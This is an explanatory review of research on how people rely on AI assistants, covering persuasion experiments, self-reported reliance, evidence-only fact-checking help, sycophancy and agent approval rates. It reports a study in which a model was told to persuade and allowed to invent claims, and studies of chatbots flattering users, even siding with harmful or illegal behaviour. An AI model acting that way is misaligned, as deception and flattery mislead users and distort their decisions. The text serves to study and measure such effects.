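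### Learning that an assistant is unreliable

Unlike Shaw and Nave, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked participants for an answer before they consulted the AI. In their first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model, for up to five minutes per question, and answered again.

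In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the model always argued against the student's first answer, on a question the student had felt unsure about. The share of students who changed their minds is therefore a switch rate for cases where the student and the model initially disagreed.

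People who are unsure may switch on a second look without any persuasion. Jones and colleagues estimated that a student with confidence *c*, on a scale from 0 (a pure guess) to 1 (certain), would switch by chance with probability (1 − c)/2, which averaged 40% for the questions in the fifth conversation. In that conversation, 95% of students switched to the answer of the model that had always been right, 80% to that of the model that had been right half the time, and 61% to that of the model that had always been wrong. Because 61% is still above 40%, four wrong answers in a row had lowered that model's influence without removing it.

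Students were no better at resisting false claims than true ones. In the fifth conversation, they switched for 76% of the true claims and 82% of the false ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Their accuracy fell from 51% to 47%, while their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%. The model was told to persuade them as effectively as it could and was allowed to make things up, which an ordinary assistant should not be, so these rates are closer to an upper limit than to everyday behaviour.

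In other experiments in the paper, students got no feedback and did not distinguish helpful models from unhelpful ones. Across the whole paper, persuasion rates were 67% for consistently helpful models and 21% for consistently unhelpful ones when people learned the answers, and 38% and 48% when they didn't. Jones and colleagues note that quick feedback is probably the exception in real life, since people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know.

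### What people say about their reliance

Students in the first experiment knew that the unhelpful model was unhelpful, although most of them had just adopted its answer. On a seven-point scale, they rated how often it had been wrong at 5.6, compared with 3.0 for the helpful model, and their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5, compared with 4.1. They were less sure why it had been wrong, and rated honest mistakes and instructions to mislead as about equally likely.

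Advisors that people rate more highly do not always have more effect on their decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a donation decision after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, but donations did not differ between the groups.

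A questionnaire can also rank groups correctly by how much they rely on an AI system but rank the individuals within each group incorrectly. Suppose everyone relies more, and reports relying more, when the system's answers are displayed one way rather than another. Among people who saw the same display, those who report the most reliance could still rely least. A designer could then use the questionnaire to compare the two displays, but it would mislead her about individual users.

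### Following a chatbot's personal advice

Self-reports are sometimes the only evidence, because people make the decision at home. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run for the UK AI Security Institute with a representative UK sample of 2,302 people. Some discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, and 75% of them later reported following its advice. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* reports that the researchers asked them two weeks after the conversation, and that the rate was 60% for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations.

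The 75% is an agreement rate, so it includes people who did what they already intended to do. People may also remember following advice that they only meant to follow.

The trial has better evidence on whether the conversations helped, because it compared them with casual ones. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* reports that the advice had no significant long-term effect on well-being compared with casual conversation. The advice may have changed little of what people did, or changed their behaviour in ways that didn't affect their well-being. Two weeks is also a short time to judge a career decision.

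### Evidence without a verdict

An assistant can help without giving an answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict. Different groups saw different parts of this output, and one group saw none of it.

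Jain and colleagues focused on the 280 sentences the fact-checker was least sure about, where its verdict was right only 60.5% of the time. People who saw the search results and quotations but not its verdict were right on 79.3% of the sentences where the verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for people without help. Where the verdict was wrong, the two groups did about equally well (64.0% and 61.5%). People who also saw the reasoning and verdict were right on 86% of the sentences where the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than people without help where it was wrong.

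An agreement rate would mean little for the group that saw only evidence, because they had no verdict to agree with. Jain and colleagues instead measured over-reliance as the amount by which help lowers people's accuracy on cases the system gets wrong. This needs a comparison group but no initial judgment. They acknowledge a flaw in this measure. The system can reach a wrong verdict from good quotations, so some of the "wrong" cases contained useful help.

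The benefit also disappeared in a later round, after the pool of participants had more practice. People without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer improved accuracy on the difficult sentences, and the full output, including its verdict and confidence score, made people less accurate than no help.

### Flattery

Agreement can rise because the advisor moves toward the judge's opinion. Researchers call a model that adapts its answers to please the user *sycophantic*. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) describes a study in *Science*, led by Myra Cheng, in which chatbots tended to side with people seeking personal advice, even when those people described harmful or illegal behaviour.

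Suppose a user is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions and an assistant on 90, with independent errors. They disagree on 34 questions, and the assistant is right on 27 of those. A flattering version of the same assistant is given the user's answer first and repeats it in a random half of the disagreements.

| Assistant | User's behaviour | Agreement rate | User's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Never switches | 66% | 70% |
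| Flattering | Never switches | 83% | 70% |
| Independent | Switches in half of disagreements | 83% | 80% |
| Flattering | Switches in half of disagreements | 91.5% | 75% |

In the first two rows, the user does the same thing, but the agreement rate rises by 17 points. In the last two, the flattering assistant has the higher agreement rate and the user is right less often, because she never sees half of the corrections. The switch rate is the same with both assistants, so it doesn't reveal the problem either. A tester could find it by asking the model each question twice, with and without the user's opinion.

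Flattery can also make people too sure of themselves. In the earlier example, agreement from an independent advisor who is right 80% of the time takes a judge from 70% to about 90% sure. If a chatbot user keeps rephrasing her question and counts each reply as independent evidence, a second agreement takes her to 97% and a third to 99%. If the chatbot was only repeating her opinion, she should have stayed at 70%.

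There is evidence that flattery persuades people. In the conversations Jones and colleagues analysed, flattery was the strategy that most often accompanied success, though this is a correlation, and people who were already being persuaded may have attracted more praise. Participants in the donation experiment rated chatbots as both more sycophantic and more trustworthy than human advisors, so noticing flattery doesn't seem to have made them distrustful. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which sycophantic advice made people less inclined to act considerately in a conflict with someone else.

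The evidence on confidence is less direct. Access to a chatbot raised confidence in the puzzle experiment, and so did the conversations with the persuasive model, but the researchers did not vary flattery by itself in either case.

### Approving what an agent proposes

An AI *agent* takes actions, such as editing files, running commands or sending emails, and it may ask the user's permission first. The *approval rate* is the share of these requests that the user grants. It is an agreement rate in a concurrent design, because the user sees the proposed action before making her own decision.

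Suppose the developers of three agents each publish an approval rate of 97%, from 970 approvals in 1,000 requests.

| What lies behind the 97% | Harmful requests | What users rejected | Harmful requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good agent and careful users | 30 | All 30 harmful ones | 0 |
| 900 trivial requests and 100 that matter | 50, all among the 100 | 30 of the 50 | 20 |
| Users who click without reading | 60 | 30 at random | About 58 |

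The developer of the agent with mostly trivial requests could reveal the problem by reporting a separate approval rate for each type of action, since users approved only 70% of the requests that mattered. The overall approval rate, like an override rate, depends on which cases reach a person, and it would fall from 97% to 70% if the agent stopped asking about the 900 trivial actions. To tell careful users from those who click without reading, the developer would have to examine a sample of requests or insert some that nobody should approve.

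Approving an agent's actions without reading them can be reasonable, because the stakes determine how much checking is worthwhile. An agent that could delete the only copy of a database needs more checking than one whose changes a user can undo with one click.

Requests also depend on each other. A user may refuse to let an agent delete a folder and then approve its proposal to move the folder instead. Her approval rate for the task is 50%, although she got what she wanted. Another user may set the agent to act without asking. She relies on it more than users who review each request, but the approval rate doesn't include her.

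### What to record about a conversation

Measuring conversational advice requires recording more than the final decision. Ibrahim and colleagues propose measures such as logging how adoption develops over a conversation, checking whether people verify answers, and following up on what happens to those people afterwards. A record based on these proposals and the experiments above might look like this one.

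| What to record | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|
| The person's own view before asking, if she had one | Influence from agreement she would have reached alone |
| The model's answer to the same question without her opinion | Independent advice from flattery |
| Which parts of the answer she accepted, and when | Accepting an argument from following a recommendation |
| Her confidence before and after | A change of certainty from a change of answer |
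| Whether she opened sources or asked elsewhere | Checking from copying |
| What happened afterwards | Good advice from persuasive advice |

If a user had no view before asking a chatbot, researchers can, as Luettgau and colleagues did, compare randomly chosen groups instead of measuring how the user's view changed. Asking everyone for a view first would change the behaviour under study, because many people use a chatbot to avoid forming one.

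Researchers can test attention directly by planting errors. Akbulut and colleagues ended a five-day study of relationship advice with a task in which 992 participants had to think of unusual uses for a household object. The AI offered some impossible suggestions, and participants believed that their bonus depended partly on giving plausible ones. Rejecting an impossible suggestion takes some thought but no special knowledge, so accepting one is better evidence of abdication than accepting a subtle mistake about physics.

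Another approach measures reliance before the person sees the answer. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) describes a method called Rel-A.I., in which people read an incomplete reply from a model and choose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. Because they haven't seen the answer, their choice reflects what they expect of the model rather than whether they agree with the answer, and it doesn't show whether they would recognise a bad one.

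Outcomes are the hardest part of the record to use. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that, for open-ended tasks, relying on a model could count as over-reliance if the person doesn't get the result she wanted. Under this rule, as under the outcome standard for yes-or-no decisions, someone who took sound advice but was unlucky has relied too much. Comparing the average outcomes of many people who took the advice with those of a similar group who went without it would even out the luck. But the outcome of advice about changing careers, for example, may take years to appear, and by then the developer may have replaced the model that gave it.
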